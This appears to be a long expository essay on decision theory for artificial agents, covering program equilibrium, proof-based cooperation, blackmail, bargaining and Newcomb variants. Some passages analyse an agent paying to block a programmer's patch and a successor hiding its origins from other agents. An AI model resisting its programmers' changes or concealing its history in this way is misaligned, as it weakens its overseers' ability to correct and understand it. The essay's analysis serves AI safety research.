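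The result changes when similar agents arise independently. Suppose a distant civilisation has built an agent whose algorithm closely resembles this one, and the designer can do nothing to affect it before it acts. Its probability of cooperating, *p*, is then the same whatever the designer installs. The comparison is again between 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting, so Son-of-CDT defects, and so do all its successors. If the distant agent reasons the same way, both get 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating. If, as Nesov suggests in the comment on Carlsmith's essay, a CDT agent does not care about what it can no longer affect, it will also refuse any trade between what it can affect and what it can't.

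Some participants in online discussions think the loss could be enormous. If the universe, or a multiverse, contains many similar reasoners, then every agent is in a prisoner's dilemma with them from the start, and most of the value at stake may lie in places that nothing a designer installs can affect. A defender of CDT replies that a designer can change which algorithm a machine runs but not what any algorithm outputs, since that is a fact of mathematics. The critics agree that nobody can change mathematics, but answer that CDT also requires imagining things that cannot happen, because in a deterministic world only one of the acts it compares is possible.

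Dweomite, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, uses this point to argue against the case for cooperating. If the twins are deterministic programs that will in fact defect, mutual cooperation is just as impossible as the mixed outcomes that Carlsmith rules out. Arbital's answer is that while an agent is deliberating, it doesn't yet know which of its outputs is impossible, but it can already see that one calculation won't give two different results. Similarly, someone who has to imagine that 91 is prime should at least imagine it prime every time. The designer at *t* = 1 doesn't need to settle this dispute, because writing a different program would have caused both copies to run it.

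### Two designers whose programs read each other

Agents with no common origin can still influence each other if they can read each other's code. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) distinguish the game in which designers choose programs from the game in which each program reads its opponent's source code and then chooses a move.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers deciding whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each submits a program, and a computer runs both. Tennenholtz relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A programmer can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

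A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that forms a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, meaning that neither designer could do better by changing only their own program. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program meet this condition. Their texts match, so both cooperate and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits anything else, the texts differ, the other designer's program defects, and the deviating designer gets at most 1.

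According to Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Ken Binmore considered players that exchange encodings of their own programs in the 1980s, but he rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with its duplicate, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it. Such a program doesn't need to be given its own source code for comparison, because a programmer can write it to reproduce that code, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) explains.

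A designer who accepts CDT can work out what to submit by the usual method. She holds fixed whatever her choice cannot influence, which includes the text of the other designer's program. Suppose that text is CliqueBot. Its output is not fixed, because CliqueBot will read her program before it moves:

$$EU(\text{submit CliqueBot}) = 1 - 1 + 2 = 2$$

$$EU(\text{submit anything else}) = 1 - x + 0 \le 1$$

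She submits CliqueBot because doing so causes the other program to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a player's choice in this setting can affect what the opponent does. Her reasoning doesn't require the designers to resemble each other, and it doesn't assume that either controls the other's decision.

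Readable code can therefore have the same effect as a shared installation. Son-of-CDT defects against the 6am clone because nothing written on one machine at 7am affects the other. If each clone were going to read what the other had written, the 7am installation could affect the opponent's move, and a CDT agent that thought the other might have installed CliqueBot would have reason to install it too. Readable code makes no difference in the case of the distant civilisation, because its agent cannot read anything written here in time.

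### Cooperation by proof

Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their texts differ at all, even if one designer has only added a comment to the code or translated the program into another language. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Two designers who cannot communicate would have to write the same text, character for character, for their programs to cooperate.

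A more tolerant program would respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. It could run the opponent's code to find out, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this loop with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the move. An opponent that always defects then gets 1 + 2ε on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half.

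The program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved about formal systems that can describe their own proofs. This result is less obvious, since each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch and colleagues report that around 95% of the roughly 100 computer science students and faculty they asked expected the search to fail and the program to defect.

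Write □*S* for "there is a proof of *S*". Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove □*S* → *S*, then it can prove *S* itself. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so the system can prove □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A* by examining the code.
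2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each part, and both programs would then cooperate. The system can therefore prove □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "*A* and *B*". Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

These steps don't require the two programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if their designers use different programming languages or formal systems. These FairBots have unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real machine has, but Critch proves a version of the theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. If that limit is high enough, two such FairBots still cooperate.

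Small differences in the rule can change the outcome. Critch and colleagues examine a program that seems more generous, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. But by the same theorem, when two of these programs meet, each proves that the other will defect, so both defect and each designer gets 1.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and it thereby gives up a point. Barasz and colleagues construct a variant, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things: that the opponent will cooperate with it, and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what a designer gets by submitting each program in the left-hand column, depending on what the other designer submits:

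| Program submitted | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each column shows the effects of the designer's choice with the other program's text held fixed. A designer who submitted CDT itself would get the payoffs in the top row, because CDT defects against every opponent whose move it cannot influence.

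FairBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove, within its limit on proof length, that the program will cooperate. A program that cooperates but has code too tangled for FairBot to find such a proof gets 0, because FairBot defects. Critch and colleagues conclude that programs like FairBot reward legible cooperation, so a causal designer has a reason to write code that others can analyse easily.

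Barasz and colleagues do not claim that intelligent agents will in fact cooperate in this way. The exchange of source code has to be perfectly reliable, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find.

### Why mutual defection is also an equilibrium

Suppose each designer expects the other to submit a program that always defects. Always defecting scores 1 against that program, and nothing scores more, so neither designer can do better than to submit a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if two moves form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always make those moves form a program equilibrium. They checked their framework in Lean, a computer system for verifying proofs.

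However, a designer would lose nothing by switching from this equilibrium to PrudentBot. Against every opponent in the table, PrudentBot does at least as well as a program that always defects, and it does better against FairBot and against itself. A designer who considered only these five programs, and thought the other designer might submit FairBot or PrudentBot, would choose PrudentBot over always defecting.

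The advantage disappears if the opponent could be any possible program. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program there is an opponent that defects against that program alone and cooperates with all others. A designer could also write a program that cooperates only with programs that always defect. Against it, always defecting would earn 3 and PrudentBot at most 1. A causal designer's best choice therefore depends on what she expects the other designer to submit, and CDT does not determine what she should expect. Knowing that the other designer is her copy does not help, because under CDT she holds her copy's program fixed just as she would a stranger's.

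There are also many equilibria between full cooperation and full defection. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can yield any payoffs the players could jointly produce, provided that each gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which here is 1. For example, two programs might each check the other's text and defect if it isn't the expected one. If both texts match, the first program cooperates and the second defects a quarter of the time, which gives the first designer an average of 1.5 and the second 2.25. Neither designer can gain by submitting a different program.

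Researchers have begun to test which equilibria programs reach. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python programs that could read each other's code, and populations of these models converged to approximate program equilibria. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, so convergence alone does not show that the models cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a process in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, and found that cooperation increased when programs could learn more about their opponents. If programs can learn nothing about their opponents, each program's input is the same whatever the other designer submits. Neither designer can then influence the other's program, and the game reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

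### A CDT player who meets FairBot after it has moved

Critch argues that FairBot is a challenge to CDT. If two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither printed move affects the other. By causal reasoning, it seems that one of them could have printed "defect" and received 3 instead of 2. But this cannot happen, because the other FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

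This is a problem for an agent that uses CDT to choose what to print. A designer instead chooses which program to submit, and her choice affects whether the opponent's proof search succeeds. If she had submitted a program that would print "defect", the search would have failed and she would have received 1. Critch describes the same causal path from a program's source code to the opponent's prediction of it, and notes that the path is complete before the program computes its decision.

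Arbital considers a player that runs CDT and plays FairBot directly. FairBot has read the player's code and has already moved. Defecting gets the player 3 instead of 2 if FairBot cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if FairBot defected, so the player defects. FairBot could foresee this from the code, so it has defected too, and each side gets 1. An LDT agent in the same position would cooperate and get 2.

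If the player had been able to rewrite itself before FairBot read its code, it would have installed a program that cooperates with FairBot. FairBot has already moved when that program acts, so cooperating still has no effect on FairBot. But FairBot cooperated because it had read the new program, so the player gets 2. If FairBot instead works only from the code the player had before the rewriting, then under CDT the player installs a program that defects, as in the case of the 6am scan, and both sides get 1.

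## Blackmail and bargaining with someone who knows the original code

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor working from an old scan can at worst withhold a prize. Someone who holds an agent's old code could also use it to decide whether to threaten the agent, or how hard to bargain with it. Soares and Fallenstein describe two blackmail problems with the same sums at stake. In ordinary blackmail, the blackmailer reads the code that the agent will run. In what they call retro blackmail, he reads the code from before the agent rewrote itself.

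### Ordinary blackmail

An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher, known for his honesty and for predicting what AI systems will do, obtains its source code. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the virus lies dormant for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is very confident that the agent will pay. For simplicity, Soares and Fallenstein assume that he predicts the agent perfectly.

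If the virus is already out, the agent faces these values, in millions of dollars:

$$EU(\text{pay}) = -100$$

$$EU(\text{refuse}) = -150$$

A CDT agent pays. The researcher can foresee this from the code, so he releases the virus and collects the money.

Now suppose that the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher takes its code. What it writes will determine his prediction, and therefore whether he releases the virus at all:

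$$EU(\text{install refusal}) = 0$$

$$EU(\text{install payment}) = -100$$

A CDT agent would install a program that refuses to pay, for the same reason that it would install one-boxing before an 8am scan. The new program would refuse even if it saw the virus, although refusing would then cost it $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein compare it to an agent that cannot tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. If the researcher always threatens agents that would pay, and mistakenly threatens refusers with probability ε, installing refusal has an expected cost of $150ε million, compared with $100 million for installing payment, so refusal is better even with imperfect prediction, as long as ε is less than two thirds.

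Refusal deters the researcher because he loses money when the agent refuses. If the agent refuses with probability ρ, releasing the virus brings him, on average,

$$100(1-\rho) - 150\rho = 100 - 250\rho$$

This is negative once ρ exceeds 0.4, so a program that refused at random half the time would deter even a risk-neutral researcher. Refusal would not deter a blackmailer who threatens everybody. Participants in an online discussion of extortion give the example of ransomware, where attackers often cannot tell in advance which victims will pay. If the threat will come whichever program is installed, a causal decision theorist installs one that pays.

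An agent could also protect itself by changing what it wants. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) imagines a perfectly rational agent that can lower its own utilities but not raise them. It gains by arranging to be punished if it gives in to blackmail, and Pruss adds that it would penalise itself for two-boxing in the same way. With the researcher's figures, any penalty worth more than $50 million would be enough. Even an agent that still followed CDT would then refuse, because paying would leave it worse off than the virus would. The researcher would foresee this, and the agent would never suffer the penalty.

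Some blackmail fails against CDT without any preparation. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. An EDT agent pays because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, and it loses $100.2 million on average. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot prevent a scandal, and it loses $600,000 on average.

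### Retro blackmail

In retro blackmail, the virus and the sums are the same, but the researcher has the agent's original source code. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows the agent can do this and allows for it in his prediction.

He has to work out what an agent running the original code would do, including whether it would rewrite itself and whether the resulting program would pay. Call the agent that he reasons about the predicted instance. Let *q* be the real agent's credence that the predicted instance would pay, which is also its credence that he will release the virus. Nothing the real agent writes now can change the original code, so CDT uses the same *q* for both programs:

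$$EU(\text{install refusal}) = -150q$$

$$EU(\text{install payment}) = -100q$$

According to CDT, a rule of refusing to pay costs $50 million times *q* and brings no benefit, so the agent remains willing to pay. The researcher predicts this from the original code, and the agent loses $100 million. An agent whose original code led it to adopt that rule would have lost nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein describe how the agent might defend its decision. If the predicted instance is going to bind itself to refuse, there will be no blackmail, whatever the agent does now. If it isn't, the blackmail will come anyway, and the agent will lose less by paying than by refusing. They want a decision theory that instead supports the argument that the predicted instance runs the same code and faces the same question, so it will reach the same conclusion as the agent. If the agent binds itself to refuse, the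 instance does too, and the researcher does not release the virus.

If the researcher is going to steal a backup of the agent's original version, rewriting itself before the theft would not help the agent, just as rewriting itself at 7am has no effect on a 6am scan. A CDT agent that expected the theft would therefore have a causal reason to destroy the backup first. If the researcher could then read only the new program, the agent could program itself to refuse and save $100 million.

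### What the agent would pay to avoid a rule of refusal

Suppose that a programmer is about to apply a patch that would make the agent refuse all such demands, and that the agent can prevent this by paying a fee *f*. By CDT's reckoning, the fee is worth paying if

$$100q + f < 150q$$

$$f < 50q$$

If the agent were certain that the predicted instance would pay, it would give up any sum below $50 million to keep the patch out. Soares and Fallenstein give the figure of $49 million, which with the ransom would leave the agent $149 million poorer.

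The argument depends on the agent holding two beliefs about the predicted instance. The agent must believe that its own choice has no influence on what the instance does, which CDT ensures by counting only causal influence. It must also believe that the instance might pay, and for a fee of $49 million it must put the chance above 98%. Soares and Fallenstein note that, under some ways of drawing the causal graph, the agent can consistently put the chance at 100%. If the agent expects the instance to reject the patch, it will reject the patch too, and an accurate researcher will find that the original code leads to rejection.

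The agent could instead start out certain that the instance would refuse. Then *q* is zero, a rule of refusal costs nothing, and CDT ranks the two programs equally. If the agent chose refusal, its belief would also turn out to be correct. But even a slight chance of error would make refusal the worse option. If there is a 1% chance that the researcher releases the virus by mistake, refusal has an expected cost of $500,000, and CDT recommends remaining willing to pay. The predicted instance would do the same calculation, so the agent could no longer expect it to refuse.

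Soares and Fallenstein use retro blackmail to explain why programmers should not leave a capable system to correct its own decision theory. They argue that such a system would correct many of its mistakes but would, by default, keep the one that leaves it vulnerable to retro blackmail. The danger is smaller if the designer writes refusal into the first version, because a blackmailer who steals the original code then finds a program that refuses. CDT tells the designer to write it that way, since her choice determines the code he reads. She would be in the position of the agent in retro blackmail only if he had studied her before she wrote anything.

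One participant in an online discussion of the problem proposed moving the cutoff back, so that an agent would act as a CDT agent would have wanted to commit to acting at some moment before the universe began. This agent would refuse retro blackmail, because the theft of its code would come after that imaginary moment. But a CDT agent would not choose to become such an agent, because it would expect the change to cost $50 million times *q*. Another participant objected that the proposal would still not help two AI systems from species that had never been in contact, since no earlier decision could have influenced both.

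### The ultimatum game

An opponent that knows an agent's code can also use that knowledge to demand a larger share of a bargain. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share. Otherwise, both get nothing. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* treats this as a model of any trade without competing offers. For example, if the only used car in town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer, a sale would give them $3,000 of gains to divide, but they may fail to agree on a price.

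Suppose offers are in whole dollars. A CDT responder accepts $1, because accepting leaves it $1 richer than refusing. A CDT proposer that knows this offers $1 and keeps $9.

People usually refuse very low offers in the ultimatum game. In one set of results that Arbital reports, responders offered a share of $10 accepted $5 in 96% of cases but $1 in only 20%. A proposer who cared only about money would therefore expect to get $4.80 by offering $5 and $1.80 by offering $1. A tendency to refuse low offers can thus lead a purely causal proposer to offer more.

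An LDT responder can exploit this effect fully if each player knows the other's algorithm. A CDT proposer works out that the LDT agent would reject any offer below $9. Offering $9 leaves the proposer with $1, and offering less leaves it with nothing, so it offers $9. If the roles are reversed, the LDT agent offers $1 and the CDT agent accepts, so the LDT agent gets $9 in either role.

A designer who follows CDT can gain the same advantage over a CDT proposer that will read her program. If she programs her agent to reject offers below $9, it gets $9 instead of $1. But an LDT opponent might not adjust its demands to the rule she installs.

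Arbital gives a more violent example, a prisoner's dilemma in which both players have nuclear weapons and a strike costs each of them $100. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing. An LDT agent that moves second can adopt a policy of defecting if the first player cooperates and striking if it doesn't. A CDT agent that knows this policy cooperates, so it gets nothing and the LDT agent gets $3.

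What happens between two LDT agents is still unsettled. If each commits itself to demanding $9, they both get nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the authors of *Functional Decision Theory*, has suggested that a responder who regards $5 as fair should accept a lower offer of *x* dollars with probability

$$\left(\frac{5}{10-x}\right)^{1.01}$$

The responder then accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, which leaves the proposer with slightly less than $5 on average. A proposer gains nothing by making a low offer, and two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness still usually reach a deal. But nobody has derived this rule, or the proposal that LDT agents should ignore all blackmail, from more basic principles. Arbital mentions a difficulty with the blackmail proposal: a blackmailer might change its own preferences until it enjoyed carrying out its threats, and then deny that it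 was blackmailing anyone.

### Whether every successor inherits the weakness

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Michael Cohen questioned whether AI safety researchers needed to worry about decision theory. He thought that if people built a superintelligent CDT agent that shared their aims, humanity's future would be more than 99% likely to be secure. He accepted that the agent would soon stop following CDT, but he trusted whatever it turned itself into.

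Yudkowsky replied that CDT might be adequate for a first system with a limited task. The system would have to think only about things near it in space, time and probability, and it would have to be neither superintelligent in every domain nor free to modify itself. If the system lacked these limits, he argued, an LDT agent could take almost all the gains from trading with it by refusing any offer below $9.99 out of $10.

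Cohen asked whether an agent free to modify itself before any other advanced AI existed could make itself impossible to exploit. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would predict that the LDT agent would ignore the attempt and keep refusing offers below $9.99. In his account, the LDT agent has already simulated how the CDT agent chooses a successor. The CDT agent sees no way for its choice to affect how the LDT agent responds to that simulation, so it builds a successor that gives in. Arbital states that later generations keep the original cutoff, so further rewriting would not remove the weakness.

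The adversary in Cohen's question appears after the rewriting, so the installation could in principle affect its demands. Yudkowsky's argument works only if it doesn't. Let *s* be the CDT agent's credence that the opponent will hold out for $9.99 whatever program it meets. Otherwise, the opponent will read the installed program and take the best terms that the program allows. Compare a firm program, which insists on an even split, with a yielding one, which settles for a cent:

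$$EU(\text{install firm}) = 5(1-s)$$

$$EU(\text{install yielding}) = 0.01$$

The yielding program is better only if *s* is above 0.998. If the opponent demanded $9 instead of $9.99, the threshold would be 0.8. A CDT agent that thought there was even a 1% chance of the opponent responding to its program would install the firm one, which would have an expected gain of about four cents over yielding. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if the agent is almost certain that the opponent will disregard the program it installs.

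An LDT opponent has a reason to hold out whatever program the CDT agent installs. If it responded to the installed program, it would get only $5 from a firm one. If it can establish that it will hold out regardless, *s* is 1, the CDT agent installs the yielding program, and the LDT agent gets $9.99. The LDT agent then loses nothing by making the threat, because it never has to turn down a deal. But if the CDT agent had installed a firm program anyway, holding out would earn the LDT agent nothing. The LDT agent must therefore be able to predict the CDT agent's choice reliably, and the CDT agent must know that it can.

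Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) defends CDT agents in general in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, arguing that a CDT agent could commit itself to whatever policy is best in advance. He is right about opponents that respond to the commitment, but Yudkowsky's opponent has decided not to respond. Either party to a bargain could make that decision, though. An agent that sees a rival committed to refusing low offers can give way, or it can commit itself to a high demand and expect the rival to give way. Following LDT does not guarantee that the rival will make the same choice.

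### Which agents count as successors

Cohen objected that the LDT agent would need a way to tell which agents to treat as successors of a CDT agent. It could not include every agent created after a CDT agent first existed, because some human has presumably followed CDT already, and the rule would then cover every advanced AI. He asked whether the LDT agent would also offer one cent to an LDT system whose human creator was descended from a causal decision theorist.

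Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, and that CDT agents should generally converge on building it. An LDT agent could then recognise it by how it reasons, without tracing its origins.

Cohen doubted that CDT agents would converge on any one successor, and he replied with a dilemma. If the LDT agent would treat some kind of new agent fairly, the CDT agent will build that kind. If not, the LDT agent's harsh terms apply to every agent created since the first causal decision theorist, and it is too late to avoid them by choosing a different theory.

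Even if CDT agents did converge on one successor, an opponent that judged only by how the installed program reasons would have to respond to whichever program was installed, so a CDT agent could get better terms by installing a different one. To keep its advantage, the opponent must also refuse to yield to a firm program that a CDT agent has built, which requires knowing something about the builder.

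LDT's supporters already have a reason to care about where a stubborn opponent came from. If somebody designed a robot to reject every offer below $9, Arbital advises offering it $9 with a probability of at most 55%. The robot then gets at most $4.95 on average, so its designer would have done slightly better with one that accepted $5. But a field's harvest should be accepted even if the yield seems unfair, because refusing it would not influence any designer.

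An LDT agent could use the same test to decide how to treat a firm program that a CDT agent has built. If CDT agents build yielding programs when they expect firm ones to fail, the LDT agent has an incentive to let firm ones fail. Having a causal decision theorist for an ancestor would then be irrelevant, which answers Cohen's example. But the LDT agent would have to know why the builder chose the program, and it could not learn that from the program alone.

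An online post, *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, describes a game in which an LDT agent does worse than a rival. Each player names a whole number of dollars, and both get what they asked for if the total is no more than $10. Suppose one player is a rock that happens to have "$9" written on it, and nobody wrote this to win the game. An LDT agent that treats the rock as part of its environment asks for $1, and the rock gets $9. The post concludes that, if rationality means winning, no agent is rational in every problem. Critics reply that the game is unfair because the payoff depends on how a player came to make its demand, not just on the demand itself. The same complaint would apply to an LDT agent that gave a program worse terms because a CDT agent had built it.

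### Hiding where the program came from

Linda Linsefors, another participant in the Facebook discussion, pointed out that Yudkowsky was assuming the LDT agent knew the successor's history. A CDT agent's successor might conceal that history, either by making the LDT agent believe that the successor had always reasoned in an LDT-like way or by leaving the LDT agent unsure. She suggested that nobody could then exploit the successor if its program were changed in the right ways.

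The opponent's uncertainty about which kind of agent it faces could be enough to protect the successor. Suppose that genuine LDT agents insist on an even split and that successors of CDT agents settle for a cent. Let *h* be the opponent's credence that it faces such a successor. Demanding $9.99 earns the opponent 9.99*h* on average, while proposing an even split earns it $5 from either kind of agent. The high demand is worthwhile only if *h* exceeds a threshold just above one half. The successor can therefore avoid exploitation without a perfect disguise, as long as the opponent has trouble telling it apart from a large enough number of LDT agents.

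CDT can recommend this kind of concealment, because hiding or destroying records affects what an opponent later learns. Concealment would be worth $4.99 per game to an agent that would otherwise have to settle for a cent. It would not help against the researcher in retro blackmail, who already has the original code. It may also arouse suspicion. If genuine LDT agents can easily prove where they came from, they have a reason to do so, and an opponent can infer that agents without such proof are hiding something.

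### A first system with no rivals

Cohen had another objection, which he thought was enough by itself. If the CDT agent is the first advanced AI and has no limits on what it can do, it will gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building a serious challenger. In his view, even a system with a limited task would secure humanity's future only if it could prevent such challengers. Once designers know how to build such a system, a different decision theory offers no additional benefit.

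This argument assumes that no LDT agent will ever be in a position to bargain with a successor of a CDT agent. It does not change what an LDT agent could extract in that position. The assumption holds only if the first system really is dominant and its control extends far enough. Two civilisations might each build an AI system before either could send a signal to the other, and the systems might meet much later as they expanded through space. Dominance on Earth would not prevent this. However, until signals or records from Earth reached it, the distant system could only guess at the original code from what it knew about the kinds of AI that civilisations tend to build.

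## Predictors who reward two-boxing and predictors whose timing is unknown

Son-of-CDT one-boxes if its installation causally influenced the predictor's information, and two-boxes otherwise. If the agent has no record of when or how the predictor studied it, the designer has to choose a single response for both cases by weighing one against the other.

### When the agent cannot tell which predictor it faces

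Let *q* be the probability that the forecast descends from the installation, and let *r* be the accuracy of such a forecast. If the forecast rests on older information, the box is full with some probability *p*, whatever the designer installs. The two programs are then worth

$$EU(\text{install one-boxing}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,[\,qr + (1-q)p\,]$$

$$EU(\text{install two-boxing}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,[\,q(1-r) + (1-q)p\,] + 1{,}000$$

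The terms containing *p* cancel, and one-boxing is better by

$$q(2r-1) \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000$$

At 99% accuracy, this is positive once *q* exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. A designer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor examined the new program should install one-boxing, which gains her $8,800 on average. At 51% accuracy, *q* must exceed 5%.

The threshold rises as the prize in the opaque box shrinks. The table keeps $1,000 in the transparent box and shows how large *q* must be before one-boxing is the better program:

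| Prize in the opaque box | Forecast 99% accurate | Forecast 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| $100,000 | 1% | 5% |
| $10,000 | 10% | 50% |
| $2,000 | 51% | never |
| $1,000 | never | never |

With the usual sums, the cutoff changes what the agent does only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure that the predictor's information is old. Since LDT one-boxes in all these cases, Son-of-CDT and LDT will usually act alike when the evidence about timing is poor.

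The cutoff matters more when the stakes are less lopsided. In the prisoner's dilemma of the earlier sections, cooperating costs 1 and gains 2 if it makes the other player cooperate too, so against an exact copy *q* must exceed one half. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate when they expect cooperation, the threshold is 62.5%, and the agent has to consider whether their prediction is based on its current code or on a version it has since replaced. In the blackmail problem, refusal saves $100 million if the researcher read the new program, and costs an extra $50 million if he read the old one and has released the virus. If the agent is sure that the old code would have paid, it should install refusal only if *q*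 is above one third.

Ignorance about timing can also make the agent richer. Suppose that half of all predictors are early, every predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent cannot tell early predictors from late ones. It one-boxes against all of them, early and late predictors foresee this equally well, and it averages $990,000. Suppose also that the designer is offered a detector that reveals the timing. CDT values the detector at $500, because it would let the agent collect an extra $1,000 in half of its encounters, so she buys it at any lower price. But early predictors who foresee the purchase leave the box empty, and the average falls to $500,500. She still buys the detector because she holds the early forecasts fixed, as she did with the 6am scan.

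### Newcomb's Revenge

All these predictors reward one-boxing, if they reward anything. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the proposal that everyone should become a one-boxer in advance, in case they ever face Newcomb's problem. He agrees that an agent who knows that a predictor is about to study it should bind itself to one-box if it can, although he thinks a bound agent no longer decides anything at the boxes. But he denies that an agent without this knowledge has reason to bind itself, and supports this with a second problem, Newcomb's Revenge.

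Revenge uses the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, and the agent may again take the opaque box or both. A demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. She left the opaque box empty if she found that the agent would one-box there, and put in $1,000,000 if she found that the agent would two-box. No agent has a reason to leave the $1,000 behind in Revenge, so every sensible agent takes both boxes. An agent disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem leaves with $1,000, and one disposed to two-box leaves with $1,001,000.

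Suppose that the predictor and the demon each examine the agent after installation and are each right 99% of the time. The designer's choice concerns only what the agent does in Newcomb's problem, because either program takes both boxes in Revenge:

| | One-boxes in Newcomb's problem | Two-boxes in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings in Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Winnings in Revenge | $11,000 | $991,000 |
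| Average if the two are equally likely | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| Average if Newcomb's problem is ten times likelier | $901,000 | $100,091 |
| Average if Revenge is ten times likelier | $100,000 | $901,909 |

If the two problems are equally likely, both programs have the same chance of getting the million, and two-boxing's expected payoff is $500 higher. But one-boxing becomes the better program if the probability of Newcomb's problem rises above 50.03%, so almost any evidence that Newcomb's problem is the more common one will outweigh this advantage.

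An online post, *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, presents the same case as the Inverse Newcomb's Problem and adds up the winnings of agents that face Newcomb's problem and the inverse once each. The two-boxer ends with $1,002,000 and the one-boxer with $1,001,000. The post argues that this is the right way to compare them, since the predictor's motives are invented and nothing makes one motive more likely than the other. A commenter replied with a third problem, in which both boxes are full only for agents that would one-box in Newcomb's problem, and the agent may take both. If prediction is perfect, adding this problem brings the one-boxer's total to $2,002,000 and the two-boxer's to $1,003,000. Since more problems of either kind can always be added, the totals aren't evidence for either strategy without a reason for choosing those particular problems.

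Revenge also prevents Son-of-CDT from considering each problem separately, as it could in the earlier cases, because what it would do in Newcomb's problem determines what it finds in Revenge. When it meets the predictor, its choice depends on how likely it thought at 7am that it would face Revenge. If it thought Revenge was just as likely as Newcomb's problem, it takes both boxes, even though the predictor has examined its new program.

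An LDT agent that chooses a whole policy would do the same. Schwarz counts followers of functional decision theory as one-boxers, and so as losing in Revenge. But another commenter on the online post pointed out that such an agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem if it understood that its winnings depended on Revenge. An agent loses if it one-boxes out of fixed habit in an environment where demons punish that habit.

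If the demon examined the agent only before installation, nothing the designer writes can affect what she put in the box, so the designer can ignore Revenge. The demon must also specify which version of Newcomb's problem she is asking about, because Son-of-CDT may one-box in one and two-box in the other. If she fills the box for agents that would two-box in the version with an early scan, Son-of-CDT gets the million without giving anything up, while an LDT agent that one-boxes against every predictor gets only $1,000.

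### Whether the successor could be anything

In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Cohen claimed that Son-of-CDT "could be literally anything", because what a CDT agent builds depends on facts about the world, such as which adversaries are likely to exist. Yudkowsky regarded Son-of-CDT as a particular algorithm.

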